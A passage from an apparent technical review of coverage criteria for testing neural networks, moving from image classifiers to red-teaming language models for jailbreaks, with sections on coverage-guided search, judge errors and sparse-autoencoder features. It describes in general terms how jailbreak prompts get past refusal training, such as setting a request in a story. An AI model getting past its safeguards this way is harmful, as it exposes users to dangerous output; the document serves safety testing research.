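The useful range in between depends on the size of the test set. In the table, 15 neurons per pattern would suit 10,000 images but be far too many for 100. Choosing the right number would still not answer Li and colleagues' objection that a covered region can contain both successes and failures.

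### Neural Coverage, a score for whole layers

A defender of coverage can answer that the neuron is the wrong unit to count. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of work on the internals of AI models, reports that many of the features researchers have located as directions in a model's activations are much closer to single concepts than neurons are. Counting these features would help with the neuron that mixes cats, foxes and cars, but not with the vehicle and the stop sign, because that example already assumes that each unit represents one concept.

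Yuan and colleagues used the layer as their unit of coverage. They built three models on MNIST from the same base network, two that generate digits and one that classifies them, and plotted the activations of the same two neurons in each. Different digits formed separate clusters in the classifier but overlapped in one of the generators, although the activations covered a similar range. A criterion based on thresholds or ranges would largely miss this difference.

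They drew up eight requirements for a coverage criterion. It should describe the continuous activations of neurons, the correlations between neurons, the distribution of a layer's activations, and how densely those activations cluster. It should also be able to use information from the training data, run as matrix operations on modern hardware, take little computation to update with each new test, and have no settings for the tester to choose. They judged that none of twelve earlier criteria meets all eight.

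Their new criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), does meet them, again by their own assessment. It uses the covariance of two neurons, which is the average product of their deviations from their means over the test set. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. If layer l has m_l neurons with activations o₁, o₂ and so on, then

$$NLC=\sum_l\frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l}\left|\operatorname{cov}(o_i,o_j)\right|$$

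NLC is high if the activations in a layer are widely spread and the neurons vary together. Here is what the formula gives for the vehicle and stop-sign neurons, with an activation of 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is absent:

| Test set | Variance of each neuron | Covariance | NC at t = 0.5 | NLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image with both objects | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| One image with both, one with neither | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100% | 0.25 |
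| One image for each of the four combinations | 0.25 | 0 | 100% | 0.125 |

NLC fixes the most obvious flaw, since a single image has no spread and scores 0. But the test set with all four combinations scores only half as much as the one with two, because the neurons vary independently in the larger set, so their covariance is zero and adds nothing to the score. NLC would therefore also mislead a tester who wanted the stop sign on an empty road.

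### What the experiments with NLC found

Yuan and colleagues first checked whether NLC reflects the variety of a test set. They compared the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with noisy copies of 100 of them, assuming that a good criterion should score the real test set highest. The table shows how much each set added to the coverage of the training data on a ResNet50.

| Criterion | 10,000 test images | 10,000 noisy copies | 100,000 noisy copies |
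|---|---|---|---|
| NC, t = 0.75 | 2.15% | 2.52% | 4.54% |
| KMNC, 100 sections | 8.52% | 26.96% | 28.37% |
| TKNP, k = 1 | 9,995 | 9,586 | 80,561 |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

Most of the older criteria scored the largest set highest. NLC scored the real test set highest on all three image classifiers, for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on a network that classifies film reviews.

A test with adversarial examples gave a similar result. On the same ResNet50, NLC was 1.0 for the ordinary test images, 2.4 for CW examples and 22.9 for PGD examples. NBC, SNAC and distance-based surprise coverage were also higher for the adversarial examples, so Yuan and colleagues added a control. They made the same kind of changes to 1,000 test images but kept only those that did not alter the network's answers. With CW-style changes, these harmless images raised NBC by 3.33%, compared with 0 for the full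 test set. Their NLC was well below that of the test set. NBC and SNAC evidently respond to unusual activations whether or not the network makes a mistake, as the earlier differences between attacks had suggested.

The most useful experiment used each criterion to guide a search for failures. It started from 1,000 test images and repeatedly changed their brightness, contrast, position, size, angle, sharpness or style. The search kept an altered image, and could alter it again, if it raised coverage and stayed within a limit on pixel changes. An unguided search kept every altered image without either check. Each search ran for at most 10,000 rounds or six hours. These are the results for ResNet50, where a lower FID means more natural images:

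| Guide | CIFAR-10, failures among images kept | CIFAR-10, FID | ImageNet, failures among images kept | ImageNet, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4,730 of 10,000 | 185.6 | 6,448 of 10,000 | 131.9 |
| NC | 1,063 of 1,817 | 176.6 | 3,309 of 4,157 | 99.4 |
| TKNP | 5,983 of 9,380 | 170.2 | 7,190 of 10,000 | 101.1 |
| NLC | 8,716 of 10,000 | 167.9 | 9,975 of 10,000 | 98.9 |

This is better evidence for coverage guidance than DeepHunter's results, because it includes an unguided search. The unguided search also had no limit on pixel changes, which slightly weakens the comparison. On ImageNet, TKNP serves as a second control. At the setting used here, k = 50, it had given every image in two large sets a unique pattern, so a search guided by it keeps almost any image within the pixel limit. That search had a failure rate of 72%, compared with 64% for the unguided search and 99.8% for NLC. Most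 of NLC's advantage therefore seems to come from NLC itself rather than from the pixel limit.

The failures found with NLC were also varied, covering 732 ImageNet classes compared with 595 for the unguided search. The main doubt is whether they were all real failures. Yuan and colleagues measured naturalness with IS and FID but didn't ask people whether the altered images still matched their original labels. Repeated changes to style, blur and angle could easily make some images unrecognizable.

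### The critical review of 2026

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examined NLC in detail. It appeared at ICSE, the software engineering conference where NLC had appeared three years earlier. The review treats monotonicity as a core principle of coverage. Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, who co-wrote it, had also helped design surprise coverage, one of the criteria that NLC outperformed.

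Their main objection is that adding tests can lower NLC. A neuron with activations of +10 and −10 on two images has a variance of 100. Adding two images with activations of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger test set is at least as thorough. Yuan and colleagues knew of this problem and let NLC change only when a new test raises it. The score then depends on the order of the tests. If the images with ±10 come first, it stays at 100. If those with ±5 come first, it rises from 25 to 62.5.

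Kim and colleagues measured the effect of image order by shuffling the same test images 20 times. The lowest score was 0.8 to 4.2% below the highest on the CIFAR-10 networks and 7.5 to 10.4% below it on the ImageNet networks. This variation complicates comparisons between similar test sets, but it is too small to reverse the result of the comparison with noisy copies, where the real test set scored at least twice as high as the larger noisy set on every network.

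NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't tell what share of the testing is done. Yuan and colleagues argue that 100% NC doesn't mean that tests have explored all of a network's behaviour either. They suggest that when a score stops rising, exploration is nearly complete. This is doubtful, since Shenao Yan and colleagues kept finding failures with PGD after NC and most of the DeepGauge criteria had levelled off.

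The last layer supplied more than 89% of the NLC total in every network the reviewers tested, which undermines the claim that NLC describes all the layers. That layer probably consists of the class scores, because Yuan and colleagues' neuron counts for the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet versions of each network differ by exactly 990, the difference between 10 and 1,000 classes. If so, NLC mostly measures how widely the network's outputs vary, and a tester might get similar guidance from the outputs alone. The reviewers recommend reporting each layer separately.

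The reviewers would also replace the sum of covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix. For two neurons, this is the product of the variances minus the square of the covariance. In the vehicle and stop-sign example, it is 0.0625 for the test set with all four combinations and 0 for the other two, which ranks them correctly. But the determinant is also 0 whenever a neuron never varies, or when a test set has no more images than the layer has neurons, so it would often be useless for large layers. The reviewers acknowledge that it takes a lot of computation and doesn't solve the problems with monotonicity and the missing maximum.

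Dola, Dwyer and Soffa take a different approach, which the reviewers describe favourably. Their input distribution coverage uses a generative model to summarise each image as a short list of properties, then counts combinations of those properties. This keeps the number of combinations manageable, but the method measures the images, not what the tested network does with them.

The review's remaining objection is to the rankings that Yuan and colleagues assumed. Coverage, variety and the ability to reveal faults are different properties, so a test set made entirely of adversarial examples needn't have higher coverage than an ordinary one. The reviewers also dispute that images with harmless adversarial changes are a weak test set. They made 101 faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier by seeding faults that imitate common developer mistakes. The ordinary test set detected 44 of the faulty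 versions and the altered images detected 46. The difference is tiny, and the reviewers appear to have altered the whole test set, while Yuan and colleagues altered a tenth of it. Still, the result shows that the assumed ranking isn't guaranteed.

Their case against the ranking by variety is weaker. On CIFAR-10, they found that noisy copies of 100 random images had almost the same overall distribution of activations as the full test set. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so 100 images can represent the data fairly well by that measure. On ImageNet, 100 images can show at most 100 of the 1,000 classes, so the full test set is clearly more varied, and NLC ranked the sets correctly there too.

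Yuan and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The review does not dispute their best result, since it calls the guided search experiment properly designed and accepts that NLC can be useful for generating tests. It criticizes using NLC to decide when a network has been tested enough, which was the original purpose of a coverage criterion.

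## Which of the reasons apply to red-teaming language models

Judging when testing has gone far enough is harder for a language model than for an image classifier. A language model takes text of almost any length and produces text in response, and developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests. Red-teamers look for prompts, often called jailbreaks, that get past this training.

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each attention layer combines information from different tokens, and the MLP layer after it processes each token separately. Both produce activations for every token, so a 200-token prompt gives each neuron 200 activations. The coverage formulas take only one activation per neuron for each input, so researchers have to choose how to combine the 200.

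### Test-set size and prompt length

Ren, Song and colleagues found in *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026) that larger test sets raise coverage on language models too. They tested seven coverage criteria on three kinds of model. Decoder-only models such as Llama-2 write text one token at a time, as chatbots do. Encoder-only models such as BERT read a whole text and are mostly used to classify it, and T5 combines the two designs. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

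For the classification tasks, Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that the model labelled correctly. They then added either 5,000 altered versions that the model got wrong ("errors") or 5,000 altered versions that it still got right ("noise"). The two enlarged sets are the same size, so any difference in coverage between them should come from the errors. The table shows how much each addition raised coverage, in percentage points.

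| Criterion | Decoder-only, noise | Decoder-only, errors | Encoder-only, noise | Encoder-only, errors | Combined, noise | Combined, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC, t = 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| KMNC, 100 sections | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| NBC | 21.6 | 22.1 | 19.3 | 19.8 | 20.8 | 19.9 |
| SNAC | 21.8 | 22.6 | 19.4 | 20.1 | 20.6 | 20.9 |

Nearly all of the increase comes from adding altered texts of any kind. Averaged over all the criteria, errors raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than noise did. (The paper gives both 0.28 and 0.32, and the values in its table average 0.23.) Many of these differences are statistically significant, but they are too small to be of much use to a tester.

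The exception is NC on decoder-only models, where errors added about twice as much coverage as noise did. NC may really be sensitive to errors in these models. But the attacks keep altering a text until the label changes, so they may have altered more of each text than the noise did.

Another of their experiments shows how size affects coverage when a set has little variety. On Llama-2, the 5,000 original texts had an NBC of 45.0%. A set of the same size, made by repeatedly altering a small sample of those texts slightly, reached only 26.3%. A larger set made from the same sample reached 36.2%, so adding near-copies raised coverage by about 10 points.

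With language models, the length of the prompts also matters. Suppose a tester counts a unit as covered if any token activates it, and each token does so with probability p, independently of the others. For N prompts of L tokens each, the chance of covering the unit is

$$P(\text{covered})=1-(1-p)^{NL}$$

With p = 0.01, a 20-token prompt covers the unit 18% of the time and a 200-token prompt 87%. Ten prompts of 200 tokens give the same expected coverage as a hundred prompts of 20 tokens. A researcher who compares test sets with equal numbers of prompts hasn't held size fixed unless the prompts are also about equally long. If the prompts that cause failures tend to be longer, coverage and failures will rise together for that reason alone.

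This result is calculated rather than measured, and the formula wrongly assumes that tokens are independent. Tokens in a prompt about cooking, for example, tend to activate many of the same units, so extra length probably adds less coverage than the formula implies.

Researchers can avoid the problem by combining the activations differently. Ren and colleagues average each neuron's activation over all the tokens. A long prompt then no longer gets extra chances to activate a neuron, but averaging can hide brief activity. If a neuron has an activation of 10 on one token and zero on the rest, its average is 0.5 in a 20-token prompt and 0.05 in a 200-token one. Researchers can also use only the activations at the last token, which can depend on all the tokens before it.

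### Coverage rises with unfamiliar prompts

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, applied the last-token approach to four models with between 125 million and 27 billion parameters. They started with 1,500 ordinary questions and added either 500 paraphrases or 500 jailbreak prompts. In the attention layers, the paraphrases raised NC by an average of 3.2% of its original value, and the jailbreak prompts by 15.2%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that NC can detect attacks.

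They also replaced 500 of the ordinary questions with jailbreak prompts or plain harmful requests, instead of adding to them, which kept the number of prompts fixed. When their results are averaged over the four models, jailbreak prompts still raised NC in the attention layers by 10.7%. Plain harmful requests, which models usually refuse, lowered it by only 0.1%. In the MLP layers, even the jailbreak prompts made almost no difference (−0.5%).

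Neuron coverage in the attention layers probably responds more to the unusual wording of jailbreak prompts than to harmful content. Two of the four models had no safety training, so there were no refusals for an attack to get past, yet jailbreak prompts raised coverage in them too. Zhou and colleagues suggest unusual templates and instructions as one reason for the rise. The comparison also doesn't separate the jailbreak prompts that worked from those that didn't, so it can't show that coverage is higher when a jailbreak works.

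Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran nearly the reverse experiment in *RACC*. They started with harmful requests and added equal numbers of four kinds of prompt, including successful jailbreak prompts. They computed five neuron-level criteria: NC, TKNC, TKNP, NLC and one that counts clusters of similar activations. The table gives the average change for SorryBench, a collection of harmful requests in 44 categories, over three models of about 7 billion parameters. The last column is for the six criteria that Wei and colleagues designed.

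| Prompts added to the harmful requests | Five neuron-level criteria | Six RACC criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | +7.8% | +1.7% |
| Other harmful requests | +8.7% | +5.8% |
| Successful jailbreak prompts | +9.6% | +7.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +21.6% | +0.8% |

Harmless prompts raised neuron-level coverage more than twice as much as successful jailbreaks did. On another collection, ORBench, harmless prompts raised it by 43.3% and successful jailbreaks by 12.9%. A red-teamer who used neuron-level coverage criteria to choose prompts would therefore tend to choose harmless ones.

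The two studies' seemingly conflicting results make sense if coverage rises with any prompt that differs from those already in the test set. Jailbreak prompts would then raise coverage in a test set of ordinary questions, as would ordinary questions in a test set of harmful requests. This explanation fits what Ren and colleagues found with noise and errors, and the finding that NBC and SNAC respond to unusual activations in image classifiers whether or not the network makes a mistake.

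The RACC criteria avoid the problem by ignoring most of what happens in the model. Wei and colleagues record a layer's activations on 100 harmful prompts and use principal component analysis to find the 64 directions along which these activations vary most. If h(x) is the layer's activations on prompt x, μ₀ their average over the 100 prompts and v_j the j-th direction, then the prompt's score on that direction is

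$$f_j(x)=v_j^{\top}\big(h(x)-\mu_0\big)$$

The simplest of the six criteria is the share of directions whose score exceeds a threshold on at least one prompt. This is NC applied to directions instead of neurons.

Harmless prompts hardly raise these scores, partly because the directions come only from harmful prompts. That is a sensible choice for safety testing, but a kind of harm that is missing from the 100 prompts may have no direction of its own, so a tester could reach high coverage without trying it. The gap between successful jailbreaks and other harmful requests is also fairly small, at 7.7% against 5.8%.

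The choice of threshold is also still a problem. Zhou and colleagues set the NC threshold separately for each model, at 0.1, 0.25, 0.75 and 50, because the models' activations differ so much in size. At the setting Wei and colleagues used, NC was already 99 to 100% on the starting prompts, so any addition could barely raise it.

Both groups left out KMNC, NBC and SNAC because finding every neuron's range over the full training data is impractical for a large language model. Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store the activations for just 8,000 prompts. Ren and colleagues did compute these criteria, but on models that they had fine-tuned for a single task each.

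### Searching with and without coverage

Image attacks find failures by using the loss to guide changes to the image, whether or not those changes activate new neurons. A red-teamer can likewise score each prompt by how harmful the model's answer is and keep improving the highest-scoring prompts. This search can succeed without raising coverage, so its success is not evidence that coverage helps. To test whether it does, a researcher has to run the search with and without coverage guidance, keeping the starting prompts, the kinds of change and the budget the same.

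Ren and colleagues came close to this design. They started from 1,000 texts, made small random changes to the wording, and stopped after 10,000 new inputs. One search ignored coverage. The others kept an altered text for further changes if it raised one chosen measure (NC, NBC or SNAC) or any of the three. On the classification tasks, they counted a changed label as a failure. On translation and summarisation, they measured the fall in BLEU, which scores how closely the model's wording matches a reference text.

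| Guide | Failures among 10,000 inputs | Fall in BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,589 | 7.11% |
| NC | 1,604 | 7.56% |
| NBC | 1,815 | 7.94% |
| SNAC | 1,801 | 7.61% |
| any of the three | 2,045 | 10.65% |

NC alone produced 15 extra failures, a difference that could easily arise by chance. All three criteria together raised the failure rate from 15.89% to 20.45%. Ren and colleagues call this 4.56-point improvement slight, but it amounts to 29% more failures for the same number of inputs. This is some of the best evidence that coverage guidance helps find failures in language models, and it agrees with the results of the NLC-guided search on image classifiers.

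As with DeepHunter, however, the guided searches' advantage may come from letting changes accumulate. They could alter the same text repeatedly, whereas the unguided search appears to have altered only the original texts. Comparing the guided searches with one that kept altered texts at random, at the same rate, would show how much of the gain is due to coverage.

If combining NC, SNAC and NBC works better than NBC alone, the gain must come from NC, which achieved almost nothing by itself, or from chance. SNAC is one of the two parts of NBC, so any text that raises SNAC also raises NBC, and adding SNAC to the other two doesn't change which texts the search keeps. The explanation Ren and colleagues give, that the criteria capture different things, therefore can't fully account for the gain.

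Computing coverage also takes time. The search with all three criteria took about 265 seconds on the classification tasks and 7,702 seconds on the generation tasks, but the paper gives no time for the unguided search. At its failure rate, the unguided search would need about 12,900 inputs to find 2,045 failures. If generating the 2,900 extra inputs takes less time than computing coverage, a tester might do better with the unguided search.

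A larger gap between this experiment and red-teaming is that a wrong sentiment label is not a harmful answer. The repeated changes may also have altered the meaning of some texts, in which case a new label or a different translation could be correct. The result makes coverage guidance worth trying on jailbreaks, with these controls in place.

### Whether fixing the failures found removes others

The language-model studies by Ren, Zhou and Wei and their colleagues focus on measuring, selecting and generating tests, so the evidence on repair still comes from image classifiers. Retraining those classifiers helped mainly with the kind of failure they were retrained on, and failures that raised coverage were no more useful for retraining than other failures.

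Language models probably present the same difficulty, because developers also repair them through further training, which changes weights that many answers depend on. A model trained to refuse 500 successful jailbreak prompts might learn to recognise their wording and remain just as vulnerable to a new approach. But language models can generalise from instructions and examples in ways that a digit classifier can't, so repairs might carry over better to new attacks.

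In a fair test, developers would sort the failures by apparent cause, train the model on failures from some causes and measure how often failures from the other causes still occur. To see whether coverage helps, they could train one copy on failures that activated new units and another on an equal number that didn't. They would also need to test on ordinary requests, since a model can avoid every harmful answer by refusing everything.

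### Strange prompts and real threats

A failure on a strange prompt, like one on an unnatural image, is weak evidence about ordinary use, but it matters if someone may attack the system. Even a prompt that makes no sense to a person can produce dangerous instructions. Attackers also choose prompts because they cause failures, and if someone publishes a successful jailbreak, a prompt that almost nobody would have typed can quickly become common. The probability that a prompt is used then depends partly on whether it causes a failure, whereas the earlier formula for the failure rate treats the two as separate.

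Testers should therefore decide what they want to measure before they filter out strange prompts. They need prompts that resemble real conversations to estimate how often ordinary users will get harmful answers, but they should keep any prompt an attacker could send if they want to learn what an attacker could achieve. They should report the two results separately, because a combined failure rate would not measure either one.

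Just as altering an image can change its correct label, rewording a request can change whether a model should answer it. A search may reword a harmful request until the model agrees to answer, but by then the request may have become harmless. In that case the answer is appropriate, and a tester who judges it against the original request will record a false failure. These points follow from how people use language models and don't depend on any measurement of coverage.

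### Concentration on a few kinds of harm

Image attacks sometimes push most of a network's wrong answers into one class, such as the digit 8. A red-teaming search can similarly produce many failures that all belong to one kind of harm. If it finds one way to elicit medical misinformation, it may generate hundreds of variations and never find a weakness on fraud or weapons.

A tester can use the formula for output impartiality to measure how evenly failures are spread across categories. If 91 of 100 failures fall in one of ten categories and the other nine categories have one each, the formula gives 0.22. A perfectly even spread isn't necessarily the goal, since some harms are far worse than others and deserve more testing.

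Coverage responds to the variety of categories in a test set. Ren and colleagues compared 2,500 texts from one class with 5,000 from the same class and 5,000 split evenly between two classes. On Llama-2, doubling the number of texts from one class raised NBC only from 31.3% to 32.7%, while splitting the 5,000 texts between two classes raised it to 45.0%. Coverage rose in the same order, as expected, in 30 of 33 combinations of model and criterion setting.

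Wei and colleagues found something similar for harmful requests. They built test sets of 100 prompts from 2, 5 or 10 categories of harm, and the values of their criteria rose with the number of categories on all three models. This result concerns the variety of the prompts, not of the failures, since a model may fail on only one of the ten kinds of request in a set.

A tester whose prompts already have category labels can count the categories instead of measuring coverage. Coverage would be more useful for large collections of unlabelled prompts, or for noticing that a category contains only minor variations on one request.

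### Judging and counting failures

Most harmful requests have no single correct response that could serve as a label. A person or another language model has to judge whether an answer is harmful, and both make mistakes.

A judge's mistakes matter most when harmful answers are rare. Suppose 1% of a model's 10,000 answers are harmful, and the judge recognises 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It will flag 90 harmful answers and 198 harmless ones, so more than two-thirds of the recorded failures will be false alarms.

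The judge's errors can create a false link between coverage and failures. Prompts that raise coverage tend to be unusual and may produce unusual answers that are harder to judge. If the judge wrongly flags more of these answers, test sets with higher coverage will appear to find more failures. Researchers can check for this by having people review a sample of answers from high-coverage and low-coverage sets.

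Rare failures also make test sets hard to compare. If one prompt in 10,000 causes a harmful answer, about 90% of random 1,000-prompt sets will contain no failures, whatever their coverage. Even if all 1,000 prompts pass, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail on one attempt and pass on the next. A prompt that produces a harmful answer 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing ten attempts in a row. An image classifier normally gives the same image the same label every time, so this source of noise is largely new.

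Counting faults instead of failures is as important for language models as for image classifiers, and probably harder. Hundreds of successful prompts may exploit one weakness, such as a tendency to comply with any request presented as research. The judge can classify each answer as harmful but cannot detect that the answers share a cause. A researcher could group the prompts by similarity, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues did with images, but two similar prompts may succeed for different reasons.

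### What sparse autoencoders add

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The aim is for each feature to mix fewer concepts than a neuron does.

In the basic design, an SAE takes the activations a, computes the feature strengths f, and uses them to reconstruct the activations as â:

$$f=\operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\,a+b_{\text{in}}),\qquad \hat a=\sum_i f_i\,d_i+b_{\text{out}}$$

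Here W_in, b_in and b_out are weights that the SAE learns, and d_i is the direction that belongs to feature i. Training minimises

$$\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term makes the reconstruction accurate. The second penalises active features, so training favours reconstructing each list of activations from fewer features. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. The directions usually have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

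In the pentagon example, two inputs covered both neurons although three of the five features had never appeared. If an SAE had recovered all five features correctly, the tester would have measured a feature coverage of 40% and known which three were missing.

Some evidence suggests that SAE features can track concepts people care about. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAE tools for the Qwen language models, tests this on toxic comments. For each language, it uses 4,000 comments to find features that are active much more often on toxic comments than on clean ones. It then labels a new comment as toxic if any of a handful of these features is active on any token. On English, this rule had an F1 score above 0.90, where 1 would mean no missed toxic comments and no false alarms.

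The same tools also measure how repetitive a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) is, based on the features its questions activate. If a small random sample of the questions activates almost all the features that the whole benchmark does, the remaining questions add little variety. Across 17 benchmarks, this measure had a Spearman correlation of about 0.85 with a measure of how few questions it takes to rank 26 versions of a model correctly.

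That result is promising for feature coverage, but it concerns the ranking of models. A benchmark can rank models very well and still miss a serious weakness they all share. Both measures of repetition probably also depend on the benchmark's size, which could explain part of the correlation but not all of it, because one of the largest benchmarks, with 26,529 questions, was among the less repetitive.

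Features could also help testers see what is missing from a test set. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) divides a concept's total activation on a benchmark by the average for all concepts. A value of 1 means average coverage, and a concept counts as missing if its value is close to zero across a whole collection of benchmarks. Testers can write prompts about the missing concepts, whereas they can't tell from a coverage figure such as 83% what to write about.

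### The limits of feature coverage

Counting features doesn't remove the effect of the number of prompts. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) reports the share of features activated at least once by prompt sets of different sizes. For several SAEs on a model's earliest layer, the share passed 99% with 2¹⁴ (16,384) prompts, though the paper also gives this number as 8K, which would be 2¹³. The share was lower in deeper layers for similar numbers of prompts. Prompt length also affects coverage if a tester counts a feature as covered when any token activates it, as in the Qwen-Scope toxicity test.

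Some uncovered features may be dead, meaning that no realistic input activates them. A tester who sees 80% coverage can't easily tell whether better prompts would activate the remaining features or whether those features are useless artifacts of training the SAE. Software testers have the same problem with code that can never run.

The SAE may also lack a feature for what a red-teamer is looking for. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns that an SAE recovers concepts less reliably if they were absent or extremely rare in the activations it was trained on, and that different languages and scripts create further imbalances. An unusual kind of harm may therefore have no feature, even though a common topic such as cooking probably has many. Full feature coverage then wouldn't show whether the tests had covered that harm.

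*Less is Enough* (2026) defines coverage by SAE features and uses those features as targets for generating varied data. It proves that its measure of coverage is exact, but this is true only because of how it defines coverage. The proof doesn't show that the features match the concepts that matter, or that a test set that covers more of them finds more faults.

Better units don't solve the problem of combinations either. Suppose one feature represents a request for dangerous information and another represents a fictional setting. A model may refuse the request when it is made plainly and write harmless fiction when asked, but comply when the request is set in a story. Two separate prompts, one for each feature, would cover both features without testing the combination.

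Counting combinations again produces criteria that are either met immediately or never met. An SAE with 32,000 features has about half a billion pairs of features, and no practical test set could cover a large share of them. Wei and colleagues count only the 2,016 pairs among their 64 directions. On the Qwen model, their starting prompts from SorryBench already covered essentially all of these pairs, so adding successful jailbreaks could hardly raise the score.

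A feature can also be active without affecting the answer. Later layers may ignore its direction, or other features may cancel it out. To check, a researcher can subtract the feature's contribution from the activations and let the model continue:

$$a'=a-f_i\,d_i$$

If changing a feature leaves the answer the same, the feature probably had little influence on it. Coverage counts the feature whether or not the answer changes. The survey also recommends measuring the effects of interventions, at least for features that follow the course of a longer text.

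A feature can represent one concept and affect the answer without separating successes from failures. For example, a feature for explosives could be active both when the model refuses a request and when it complies. Li and colleagues raised this objection to coverage in image classifiers, and SAEs do not remove it. Before relying on feature coverage, testers would need to compare prompt sets of equal size and prompt length to see whether the sets that activate more features reveal more separate weaknesses.

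### Reasons and verdicts

| Reason for the poor results on image classifiers | Verdict for language models | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Larger test sets raise coverage | Carries over | Measured by Ren and colleagues |
| | Longer prompts can have the same effect | Calculated, assuming independent tokens |
| Coverage rises with unusual inputs, whether or not they cause failures | Carries over | Measured by Wei and colleagues; supported by Zhou and colleagues |
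| An attack can find failures without help from coverage | Carries over, though coverage guidance may add some failures | Inferred for harmful answers; Ren and colleagues measured the gain for wrong labels and lower BLEU |
| Retraining on the failures found may leave others in place | Probably carries over | Inferred from image classifiers |
| Unnatural inputs are weak evidence | Carries over for ordinary use; lapses for prompts that an attacker can send | Inferred |
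| Failures can pile up in one class | Changes into concentration on a few kinds of harm | Inferred for failures; Wei and colleagues measured the effect of variety in prompts |
| Misclassifications are a poor count of faults | Carries over and gets harder, with fallible judges and rare failures | Inferred, with calculated examples |
| One neuron can mix several concepts | Carries over for neurons; SAE features are a partial answer | Some evidence from *Qwen-Scope*; no measured link to faults there |
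| Separate units miss combinations | Carries over, even with SAE features | Inferred; Wei and colleagues measured how quickly pairs can fill up |
| An active unit may not affect the output | Carries over, even with SAE features | Inferred |
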